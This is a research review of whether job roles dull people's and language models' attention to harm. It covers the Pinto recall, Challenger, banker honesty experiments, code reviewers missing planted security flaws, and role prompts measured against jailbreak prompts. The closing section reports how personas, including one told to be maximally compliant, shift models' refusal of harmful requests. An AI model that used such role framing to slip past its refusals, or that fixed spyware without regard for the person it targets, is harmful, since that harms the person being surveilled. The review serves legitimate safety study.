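Other findings on conduct are mixed. Mårtensson describes research in which leaders who thought concretely were more likely to see moral principles as annoying obstacles, while leaders who thought abstractly took a more positive view of following them. This is close to what the premise would predict for someone absorbed in getting a job done. But she also describes a study in which abstract thinkers were more willing to break ethical rules for a greater good, such as being dishonest to secure larger donations to charity. Thinking about a high-level purpose can help someone justify a harmful step as well as recognise the harm. For example, a man might justify his spying program by describing it as a way to keep his family safe.

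People's moral judgements also may not predict what they would do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. How close they were to the potential victim made more difference to what they said they would do than to what they judged acceptable. If the two responses depend on different things, people could judge strangers more or less harshly without changing their own decisions, or change their decisions without changing their judgements. Someone who repairs the spying program is making their own choice, and the partner it affects is a stranger they will probably never meet.

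The most important difference, though, is that participants in the moral experiments didn't have to notice the harm themselves. They read what the person did, which was impossible to miss in the flag story, and were then asked whether it was wrong. A programmer who opens a file to fix how it handles photographs may never learn whose phone the program runs on, and nobody asks whether the fix could hurt anyone. Concrete thinking could make people judge harms more severely when someone points them out, but also make them less likely to notice such harms on their own. To test this, researchers would have to give people a practical task with a harmful purpose that the instructions don't mention, vary whether they attend to means or ends, and record who raises the problem unprompted.

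## Professional roles and moral judgement among engineers

At work, people often have to notice harm that nobody points out to them, so studies of working life are closer to a debugger's situation than experiments with taboo stories are. But besides affecting whether someone thinks about steps or purposes, a job brings targets, colleagues, a boss and duties to particular people, and any of these could change what that person treats as a moral matter.

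### One person with two occupations

Different kinds of people choose to become engineers and managers, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of either role. Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues (2012), in *Different hats, different obligations*, avoided this problem by studying people who have two occupations at once, such as engineers who are also managers, and army medics, who are both soldiers and carers. They describe an occupational identity as implicit knowledge about what one owes to whom, and the situation determines which identity comes to mind. In one field study and two experiments, the obligations tied to an identity influenced people's moral judgements at work as the theory predicted.

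The prediction depends on the kind of obligation the identity carries. Some obligations are absolute and owed to everyone, while others depend on a relationship. An army medic, for example, might think as a medic that a wounded enemy deserves the same treatment as a wounded comrade, but think as a soldier that the comrade comes first. A role should therefore strengthen concern for a person if its duties extend to that person, and may weaken it if they don't.

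Engineers have duties to people other than their clients. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* observes that professional societies often write an obligation to the public into their codes. If "debugger" brings to mind an engineer bound by such a code, the role could make someone more concerned about the woman whose messages the spying program forwards. But the word may instead suggest a helper whose only duty is to deliver a working program to whoever brought it in, in which case the role involves no duty to her. The theory allows both outcomes, and the content of the role determines which one occurs, however detailed the role is.

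An experiment with nurses illustrates a role that strengthens moral constraint. In *When You Think of and Identify Yourself as a Nurse* (2024), 90 nurses from two Chinese hospitals put jumbled words into order to make sentences. For half of the nurses, 15 of the 30 sentences concerned nursing. All of them then judged ten dilemmas about harmful acts, each in two versions. In one version the act did more good than harm, and in the other it did not. The researchers used the answers to calculate two scores:

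U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

R₁ is the share of harmful acts that people reject when the harm outweighs the benefit, and R₂ is the share they reject when the benefit outweighs the harm. U measures how far judgements depend on consequences, and D measures reluctance to cause harm regardless of consequences. Across all the nurses, R₁ was 63% and R₂ was 49.9%, which gives a U of 0.13 and a D of 0.57. D was higher in the group given the nursing sentences than in the other group (0.61 against 0.53), while U did not differ significantly (0.12 against 0.15).

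So the reminder made nurses more reluctant to accept harm but no better at telling worthwhile harm from pointless harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern for system prompts, which changed models' threshold for refusing more than their sensitivity. However, the dilemmas stated the harm outright, as the taboo stories did, so they did not test whether nurses would notice it.

### A recall office with no moral question

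In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (2013) describes his own failure to notice an ethical problem at work. He joined Ford in 1972, just after finishing a business degree, having protested against the Vietnam War and criticised companies for their conduct. A year later he was coordinating the company's recalls and making the first recommendation on new ones. He voted twice against recalling the Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision.

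When he took over, about 100 recall campaigns were under way, more than half of them for safety reasons. To cope, he looked for failures that were frequent or had a directly traceable cause. Reports of burning Pintos were few and pointed to no clear defect, so he filed them with the rest. One came with photographs of a car in which several people had died. The photographs disturbed him, but he did not mark the report as a special case.

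Gioia later saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot. He was revolted, and soon afterwards he put the car up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had brought it to them, since it did not meet their usual criteria, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. They then learned that 8 of the 11 cars in Ford's crash tests had suffered potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures. They compared the Pinto with competing small cars, found it the worst but not by a wide margin, and again voted against a recall.

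Gioia explains this by a script, a learned pattern for recognising a situation and acting in it. Scripts let people handle familiar cases quickly but also lead them to overlook whatever does not fit. The recall script covered frequency and cause but had no ethical step. Before he joined Ford and after he left, Gioia would have said that the company had an ethical obligation to recall the car, but he remembers the issue having no strong ethical overtones while he worked there. He owned a Pinto throughout that time and sold it to his sister.

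Gioia's case is good support for the idea that a job can keep a moral question from arising, but it fits the argument about concrete thinking badly. Gioia noticed the harm, since he knew that people might be dying, but he treated it as one small problem among many. The criteria that led him to dismiss the reports were also fairly abstract, because they reduced each accident to an instance of a category. His concern came back when he stood in front of a particular wreck, which agrees with Gong and Medin's suggestion about the emotional force of concrete details.

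The account is limited as evidence because it is one man's memory of his own conduct. He lists less flattering explanations himself, including that his earlier values were shallow, that he gave in to pressure and that he weighed costs against benefits as Ford did. He also considers that he may be rewriting history. Still, his explanation has a testable practical consequence. He expects codes of ethics and general exhortations to do little because they aren't attached to any particular task, so he recommends training people to stop and think at a set point in their routine. For a code reviewer, that would mean a checklist question about the program's purpose.

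### Business frames and role morality

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who studied decisions in organisations, offered a different explanation. They argued that people first classify a decision, for example as business or ethical, and then apply the standards for that class. In their 1999 experiments, participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. They were less likely to keep the agreement when there was a weak penalty for breaking it than when there was none. With a penalty, participants tended to see a business decision and weigh the fine against the savings, whereas more of them saw an ethical decision when there was no penalty. Tenbrunsel and Messick later used the term "ethical fading" for the process by which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision, and suggested that euphemisms contribute to it. Gioia recalls, for example, that Ford's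 legal office banned the word "problem" from public use and approved "condition" instead.

Organisations may encourage this kind of calculation in general. In *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2015) ran five experiments on whether people feel less obliged to return a favour in an organisation than in a personal setting. They linked the weaker obligation in organisations partly to a calculating mindset. A request to debug a program involves no fine and often no company, so the business frame applies only loosely. A technical frame would be a closer equivalent, in which someone sees the crash as an engineering question and judges the answer by whether the program runs.

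Under role morality, by contrast, professionals see the moral question but leave it to somebody else. A defence lawyer may believe that a client is guilty and still argue for acquittal, because it is the court's job to decide. *Contrasting Role Morality and Professional Morality* warns that people who think this way may believe they can give up moral responsibility while acting in the role. A debugger who reasoned like this would recognise spyware but say that the owner should decide whether to use it.

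Being a subordinate may have a similar effect. In *Feeling Obliged to Follow*, researchers reminded 615 full-time employees of either their work or their private lives, then told them to follow a rule that helped an organisation but might be unethical. Among employees who readily accept differences in power, those reminded of work complied more. A user who tells a model acting as a debugger to "fix this" is also giving an instruction, so a role prompt could increase deference without making the model less likely to recognise the harm.

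The prestige of a role may also matter. *Professionalism and Moral Behavior* reports that people who took the role of a professional employee behaved less ethically than those who took the role of a regular employee, and that seeing oneself as a professional accounted for the difference. In a Cornell University study, people who thought of themselves as highly professional were more vulnerable to conflicts of interest, which Hindustan Times' *Professional people are more vulnerable to unethical behaviour* (2022) attributes to misplaced confidence that they could control their own biases. Ethical Systems' *Professionalism and Ethics* adds that reminding people of their professional duties may lead them to separate moral considerations from those duties. Role prompts often include "expert" or "senior", so an experiment that compared "You are an expert debugger" with no role would mix the effects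 of job and status.

Marquardt, Gantman and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete professional identity goals override moral concerns*, found that motives also affect moral judgement. They gave people committed to a career in business or law fabricated negative feedback about their aptitude for it. The participants then endorsed immoral conduct by members of that profession, apparently to strengthen their own claim to belong. The effect came from a threat to something they wanted, and a job title alone poses no such threat.

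The explanations make different predictions about a debugger who receives the spying program:

| Explanation | If nobody mentions harm | If someone asks whether the program could hurt anyone |
|---|---|---|
| A job script without an ethical step | Fixes the crash and says nothing | Sees the harm, perhaps with surprise |
| A technical or business frame | Fixes the crash and says nothing | Sees the harm, but may find the question beside the point |
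| Role morality or deference | Fixes the crash, perhaps with a remark | Sees the harm and says that the decision belongs to someone else |
| A role with duties to the public | Raises the harm | Sees the harm and may refuse to help |

In the first two rows, the role interferes with how the person assesses harm, or at least with whether they think to assess it. In the third row, the role changes only what they do about the harm.

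### The management hat

The best-known story about an engineer changing roles comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers discussed the matter privately. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

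In this case concern for safety came with the technical role, and it weakened when Lund set that role aside. The engineers also attended to mechanical details, such as the temperature of a seal, while the managers thought about the schedule and the customer. If attention to how things work always made people less concerned about harm, the managers should have been more worried about safety than the engineers.

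Lund told the presidential commission investigating the accident that Thiokol normally had to show its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt it had to prove they were not. The evidence about the seals did not change during the private discussion, but his testimony suggests that the managers now required more of it before they would oppose a launch. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion, with no sign that Lund had become less able to recognise the danger. The case is also a poor test of the "hat" itself, because Lund changed his mind with a superior in the room and an important customer waiting.

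The technical role did not always protect the crew, either. In her 1996 history of the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had spent years coming to accept damage to the seals as normal, because each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. Something similar happened in Gioia's recall office, where one more burned car fitted the pattern of an ordinary accident. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* describes teachers of engineering ethics as especially concerned with helping engineers resist social pressure at work. Resisting pressure would have helped on the night before the launch, but it can't help engineers who no longer recognize the problem.

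The Challenger and Pinto cases also differ from the spying program in what causes the harm. A leaking seal or a ruptured fuel tank hurts people by failing, so an engineer who cares only about whether the product works has a reason to object. The spying program hurts people when it works, so a debugger with the same priority would see the crash as the defect and its repair as a success. Stories about conscientious engineers are therefore weak evidence that a technical role makes someone alert to harmful code, although they suggest that the role would help with dangerous malfunctions.

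### What engineering students learn to leave out

Harm of the second kind depends on how people use a technology, and engineering students seem to lose interest in that during their training. The sociologist Erin Cech repeatedly surveyed 326 students at four American colleges for *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). According to Glessmer's (2025) summary, she measured their beliefs about professional and ethical responsibility, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. The students left their programmes less committed to public welfare than when they entered, and those who went on to engineering jobs did not regain that interest.

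According to eCampus News (2014), Cech was concerned that the students considered social problems irrelevant when they designed a product. She described knowledge of public welfare as "kind of bracketed off", but did not conclude that the students had become unaware of such problems. In slides based on the study, she proposes a "technical/social dualism" as part of the explanation. This dualism separates technical tasks from social ones and gives the social ones less value. Her account comes close to the first premise of the argument, that technical roles direct attention away from what a thing is for. It also suggests that the knowledge remains available, so an engineer who says nothing about a harmful use might describe it accurately if asked.

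The decline could have other causes. Students grow older and start looking for jobs during college, and some of those who care most about social questions may leave engineering. Cech's stronger evidence is that students' beliefs were related to what their programmes emphasised, and that students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their courses than mathematics and science. Some students disputed her findings from their own experience. Even if she is right about the cause, years of lectures, grades and friendships are a much larger influence than a one-sentence instruction to act as a debugger.

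### Reminding bankers of their job

An experiment on bankers resembled a role prompt much more closely, because its only intervention was a few questions. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked one group seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the other group seven questions about unrelated topics, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss paid about $20, and participants knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win.

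Honest reports would average about 50% wins. The control group reported 51.6%, and the group that had answered questions about work reported 58.2% (p = .033). The same kind of questions had no significant effect on 133 employees in other industries. Questions about banking also had no significant effect on 222 students, so it is less likely that merely thinking about money caused the cheating.

When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that the work questions did not make bankers more eager to be the best at what they do. A separate experiment with 142 bank employees found no change in how honest they expected other bankers to be. But bankers who had answered the work questions agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and people who agreed more with that statement reported more wins. This suggests that values explain the effect. The design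 did not involve attention to concrete steps, and anyone who reported a false toss knew that it was false.

The finding has not replicated well elsewhere. Maurer (2019), in *Honesty in Regional Cooperative Banks*, repeated the experiment with 136 employees of four small German banks. Answering questions about work again made employees think of banking, as measured by a word puzzle, but it did not increase cheating. Both groups cheated, with employees who had answered the work questions reporting 56.1% wins and the control group reporting 58.0% (p = .497).

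A larger project that Zoe Rahwan and her colleagues published in 2019 also found no significant increase in dishonesty, and FORRT's replication record, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, lists it as a failure to replicate. However, the project had trouble recruiting the kind of bank the original study examined. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to let their staff participate.

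Culture may vary from bank to bank, as Maurer and Rahwan both suggest, but the data can be explained without such differences. The questions about work increased reported wins by 6.6 percentage points in the original study and reduced them by 1.9 in Maurer's. The gap between these effects is 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.4, so chance could just about account for it. The original effect may have been an overestimate. Maurer also notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called in 2012 for systematic replication of experiments that rely on subtle reminders. That concern applies equally to the study of nurses that used jumbled sentences.

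Of these studies, the banker experiments best separate the influences on behaviour, because both groups faced the same coins and prizes. In the Pinto and Challenger cases, people's duties, incentives, colleagues and information all changed along with their role. But even seven questions about a job can bring several things to mind, including workplace norms, the wish for status and outsiders' views of the profession. None of the studies kept the occupation the same and varied only whether people attended to the steps of a task or to its purpose. They can therefore show that a role matters for moral judgement or conduct, but not that a low construal level causes the effect.

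Some of these influences don't apply to a language model, which has no salary, promotion or colleagues even when it is told that it is a debugger. But it has learned from what people have written about debuggers, which makes one criticism of the banker study especially relevant. Maurer reports the suggestion that bankers who were thinking about their work behaved as the public expects bankers to behave. Those expectations were low, since people surveyed by Cohn and his colleagues guessed that bankers would report 64% wins, more than they guessed for prison inmates. Debuggers have no comparable reputation for dishonesty, but they are known for fixing the problem they are given, and a model might imitate that.

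## What human code reviewers notice and miss

Researchers can plant a problem in a program, have working programmers review the code and count how many mention the problem. This makes studies of code review more relevant to the debugger and reviewer roles than experiments on bankers or memories of a recall office. But the planted problems are bugs and security flaws, so the experiments measure whether reviewers notice faults in how a program works. There is much less evidence on whether they notice what the program is for.

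### From a proposed change to a verdict

A review begins when a programmer proposes a change to a shared program. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes the process at Microsoft. The programmer collects the new, deleted and modified files, writes a message about the change and chooses reviewers. The reviewers open the change in a tool that highlights the altered lines, and they attach comments to particular places in the code. The programmer replies or revises, and eventually the reviewers sign off.

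A reviewer therefore works mainly from the altered lines and the author's explanation of them, neither of which has to show what the whole program does. If the man with the spying program submitted his repair this way, the reviewer might see a dozen lines about image files and his explanation that they fix a crash.

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. More programmers (44%) ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing than any other reason. But only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects, and 65 of those dealt with logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five concerned security. The largest group, with 165 comments (29%), suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines.

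Bacchelli and Bird favour a simple explanation: reviewers comment on superficial issues because they don't understand the rest of the code. Programmers told them that finding defects takes more understanding of the code than any other aim of a review, and several admitted that people comment on formatting because it is easy. Another explanation is that reviewers who attend to style stop thinking about anything deeper, which would support the argument about the reviewer role.

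Reviewers do ask about purpose. Questions and answers about what a change meant formed the second-largest group of comments, and a senior developer said that the hardest part of a review was understanding the reason for the change. But the man is changing his code only because photographs crash his program, and that fully answers a reviewer's question about purpose without revealing whose photographs they are.

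How much context reviewers have also matters. Most programmers (91%) said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and one explained that even a small change can require reading far more code than the change itself. Someone who receives a stranger's program and a crash report has even less context. These figures come from one company in 2012, however, and don't show what the reviewers missed, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the code.

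### Experiments with planted flaws

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues wrote about 140 lines of code that managed employees' holidays and asked 146 people, most of them experienced developers, to review it. The participants knew only that the study was about improving code review. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw. It inserted user input directly into a database command, so an attacker could add a command of their own. For the other 66, the code accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug.

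The SQL injection flaw was much easier to spot. Of the people who had it in their code, 52 (65%) reported it, while only 14 (21%) of those who had the unchecked number reported that. Both flaws come from the same mistake, trusting what users enter, but SQL injection is a textbook attack that is easy to recognise. Reviewers may also recognise a harmful program more easily if it resembles one they have heard of.

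The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. On this second look, 13 of 28 people found the SQL injection flaw and 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. Many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices". The other 60 still didn't find the flaw, so a warning helps only people who can recognise the problem once they look for it.

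No group took a second look without a warning, so the extra time may account for some of the improvement. But none of the 70 participants, out of 146, who had missed the ordinary bug earlier reported it on the second look. This suggests that the warning caused the improvement, and perhaps that participants looking for vulnerabilities paid less attention to other faults. This evidence is weak, because people searching for a vulnerability might not bother to write down a different kind of bug.

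*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, had a proper comparison group. It randomly divided 150 people into four groups and gave them all the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unprotected password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group received no special instruction. A second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the second group's instruction and a security checklist, which had 22 items for one group and only the 7 relevant to this code for the other.

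The table shows how many people in each group found each flaw.

| Instruction | People | Password in the log | Outdated scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the two flaws, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate rose by a factor of about 4.5, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

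Reviewers without the instruction gave different reasons for missing the two flaws. For the password in the log, they most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. For the outdated scrambling, they most often cited a lack of knowledge. Three people said finding it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. So when a review doesn't mention a flaw, the reviewer may not have looked for it, may not have known about it or may have left it to others.

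The results show that an ordinary request for a review leads to few comments about security, and that stating the goal changes this. Because everyone in the experiment was a reviewer, we can't conclude that the reviewer role suppresses attention to security. That would have required another group that read the same code without being asked to review it.

We also can't tell from the results whether the instruction improved reviewers' sensitivity (their ability to tell flaws from harmless code) or only lowered their threshold for flagging something. The researchers counted the planted flaws that people found but not the harmless lines that they wrongly criticised. Suppose that reviewers without the instruction had flagged 1% of harmless passages. If instructed reviewers had flagged 14%, their sensitivity would have been the same and only their threshold would have changed. A lower threshold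 probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since many participants said that they had not been thinking about security at all.

The failure of the checklists is relevant to Gioia's advice to build an ethical question into the routine of a job, but doesn't refute it. Everyone with a checklist had also received the general instruction, and a checklist might help people who had not. Some participants ignored the checklist or opened it only after finishing the review, while others said that they had returned to the line with the password because of it. In practice, plainly telling reviewers what to look for may provide most of the benefit.

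### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, perhaps the best-known study of it in radiology is a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

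Expertise does not reliably keep people from missing things they aren't looking for. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 people and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected item, compared with 62% of novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts sometimes do worse. In Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They see this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to ignore whatever does not help them match prints. An "expert debugger" might ignore a program's purpose for the same reason.

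The comparison with code has limits, because anyone who notices the gorilla knows what it is, whereas no single line of the spying program shows its purpose. A reviewer has to put together that the program hides its icon, reads incoming messages and sends copies to another phone, and then infer that the phone's owner has not agreed to this. They could read every line attentively and still fail to make that inference.

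Inattentional blindness fits better when the code contains an obvious sign of its purpose, such as a function named after the partner or a comment about keeping the program hidden from her. Someone tracing a crash could miss such a line, as the radiologists missed the gorilla. If the name has no bearing on the crash, the debugger would also have a good technical reason to ignore it.

Radiologists who find one abnormality are less likely to notice others. Debuggers could be prone to this, since they usually know what fault they are looking for and can stop when they find it. Braz and her colleagues checked for a similar effect in their 2021 experiment but found no significant relationship between reporting the ordinary bug and missing the vulnerability. But their participants were not looking for a particular fault, so they had less reason than a debugger to stop after finding one.

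### Harm as somebody else's job

Programmers may also recognise that a program could hurt people without seeing this as their concern. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most readily acknowledged that such systems could do harm, but they usually thought someone earlier or later in the process should deal with it.

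Widder and Nafus relate this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also lets programmers treat anything outside their own part as not their business. One participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer had used the pipes for gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun". Another built demonstrations of machine translation and left any bias in the output to the client who would run the service. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the pattern as taking responsibility only for the components under one's direct control, which for a debugger may be a single faulty function.

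Most of these cases resemble role morality, but the division of labour can also keep engineers from learning what their work is for. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users, and said this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". If his engineers never hear how a client uses the software, they can't judge that use.

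In another case, a client asked a team to build what it called "object tracking". One developer watched the videos the client had supplied to train the system and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idle time. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team to look at the data. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew. The videos revealed a harm that the client's abstract description had hidden, contrary to the assumption behind the argument about debuggers.

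They also found that the same people talked about harm more freely once they stepped outside their engineering role. One participant, who worked on a general-purpose AI framework, struggled to answer when acquaintances asked whether his work helped drones kill people, because he could not deny it. This is some of the best support for the idea that a technical role stops people from using what they know about harm, even though they still know it. But this evidence comes from interviews, so it shows how people explain their responsibilities, not what they would notice in a piece of code. The interviewers had also raised the subject of harm themselves.

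### Reminding programmers of their ethics

If working in a technical role makes people overlook ethics, a reminder might help. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. In the study, 63 students and 105 professional developers read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work and said what they would do. About half read a brief version of the code and learned that the company in the stories had built its culture on it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

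The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or for professionals. This was a demanding test because the comparison group had also heard about ethics. The experiment shows that the code added little to a general reminder, but not how either compares with no reminder.

One dilemma was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced their emissions only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write such software. Among all participants, 12 students and 42 professionals said they would. The students who remembered the scandal may already have been more interested in ethics, so remembering it may not have changed their answers. But the result resembles the one for SQL injection, which reviewers found more often because they already knew what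 an attack looked like.

The dilemma described the software's purpose to the professionals, and 40% still said they would write it. They were answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake, and may have behaved differently at work. Even so, many programmers who help with a harmful program could be well aware of its purpose, so their help doesn't show that they missed the harm.

McNamara and colleagues found that a full code of ethics had no effect, while Braz and her colleagues found that a short instruction about security had a large one. The first study measured how people decide what to do about a known problem, and the second measured whether they find a hidden one. The contrast still fits Gioia's doubts about codes of ethics.

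### Do reviewers object to a program's purpose?

Programmers sometimes raise ethical objections to each other's code. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, examined 2,000 comments on a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They judged that 315 accused a post of violating a human value. One commenter, whom nobody had asked to consider misuse, objected that spammers could use the code in an answer to send thousands of unwanted emails.

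Such cases may be rare, because the researchers defined values broadly enough to include pleasure and personal success. The objections also had little effect on the posts. About three quarters received no negative votes, and their authors seldom edited them, although they often replied politely.

*Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (Win, Wang and Tan, 2023) came closer to code review. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, for discussions containing words such as "ethic" and "unfair". They kept 316, including some about pull requests (proposed code changes), and sorted the complaints into 15 types, none of which was a program with a harmful purpose. The most common complaint, with 49 cases, was that someone had copied code without giving credit. The types closest to the spying program were privacy violations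 and features that users had no chance to accept or refuse, with 36 cases each. In another study of GitHub, *Exploring Moral Principles Exhibited in OSS* (2023), the category "harm" covers insults between developers.

These studies don't measure how often reviewers overlook a harmful purpose, because they include only the concerns that somebody expressed. Open-source projects may also attract few openly harmful programs, which would leave reviewers little to object to. To measure what people miss, researchers would need to give them harmful programs and record who objects. A search found no such experiment with human reviewers, though one would not be hard to run. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested physicians' attention by putting an out-of-place medical finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who* into a written radiology report. Researchers could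 similarly place signs of spyware in a program.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota did test whether reviewers would detect bad intentions. They sent the developers of the Linux operating system small changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", that appeared to fix minor problems but would have introduced vulnerabilities. When the experiment became widely known in 2021, Linux developers objected that it was unethical and, as Win and colleagues report, that it had wasted reviewers' time. They then banned the university's contributions for a time. The researchers sent too few changes to show how often reviewers would be deceived, but their method took advantage of how review works. A small change with a plausible explanation gives the reviewer something definite to check, and that check doesn't cover the author's intentions. The man with the spying program would not have to lie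 about his change, because it does fix a crash.

The security experiments are still the best guide to how a reviewer would treat his program. They suggest that someone asked only for a review would seldom mention the partner, and someone asked to look for ways the code could hurt people would mention her much more often. The second prediction is safer, because Braz and her colleagues showed that naming a goal increases attention to it, but did not test whether naming a different goal, such as tidiness, reduces attention to harm below its usual level. Both predictions also assume that reviewers can recognise spyware when they look for it, but most reviewers whose code contained the unchecked number never found it, even after a warning.

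## Role prompts and refusal in language models

Braz and her colleagues changed what human reviewers found by adding a sentence or two about security to their instructions. A role prompt can be just as short, and the third premise of the argument is that its wording affects language models as a job affects people. Researchers have given models many roles, including safety monitor and vampire, and counted how often they refuse harmful requests. They have also tested software engineer, reviewer and debugger roles, but without giving the models harmful code to fix or review. We therefore have to infer the effect of a debugger or reviewer role partly from the effects of other roles.

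### How a role prompt reaches the model

A role prompt doesn't alter the model itself. The surrounding software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The model then writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, express this as

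rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where f is the model, p is the role prompt, hₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to the previous round, uₜ is the user's new message and rₜ is the reply. Leaving p empty gives the baseline without a role. The role prompt stays in the input throughout, but it makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

A role prompt affects a model's output because of what the model learned in training. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict text by and about all kinds of people, so the word "debugger" makes it more likely to write what debuggers write. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions, answer as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. A role about safety could strengthen those refusals, but a role very different from the ordinary assistant could weaken them if the training examples of refusal mostly show that assistant.

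Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a role's effect depends on training. Two of their six models had been trained to reason on a larger model's outputs, without any safety examples. These two refused almost nothing, and no role restored their refusals.

### Roles whose purpose is safety

Hu and his colleagues tested twelve roles, each in long, short and minimal versions. One was a Safety Monitor, a specialist in spotting harm who considers the intent behind a request as well as its content. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful replies, the long version raised the number of prompts that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused from 42 of 79 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The minimal version, just "You are a safety monitor", raised the refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. So a job title alone can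 change how often a model refuses, at least when the job is to prevent harm.

The 53.2% matches the rate with an empty system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, which describes it as a helpful assistant, the rate was 55.7%, so the role's gain over normal use is slightly smaller. The gains were also smaller on two larger sets of harmful requests, from 62.0% to 66.8% on one and from 63.2% to 65.6% on the other. None of the three sets included harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the Safety Monitor role made the model better at recognising harm or more likely to refuse any request.

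Another of the twelve roles was a senior software engineer, whose code should be "correct first, clean second, and fast third". Like Anthropic's sample debugger, this prompt doesn't mention what the code is for. Hu and colleagues report only an average refusal rate for all twelve roles. For Qwen2.5-7B, that average over the three sets was 59.4%, against 60.3% with the default prompt. The eleven roles other than the Safety Monitor average about 58.7%. The same calculation gives drops of about half a percentage point for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

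Most of these roles therefore seem to have had little effect on refusals, although an average over eleven roles could hide a sizeable drop in one of them. One of the eleven was an assistant told to be as compliant as possible, and that role may account for much of the small decline.

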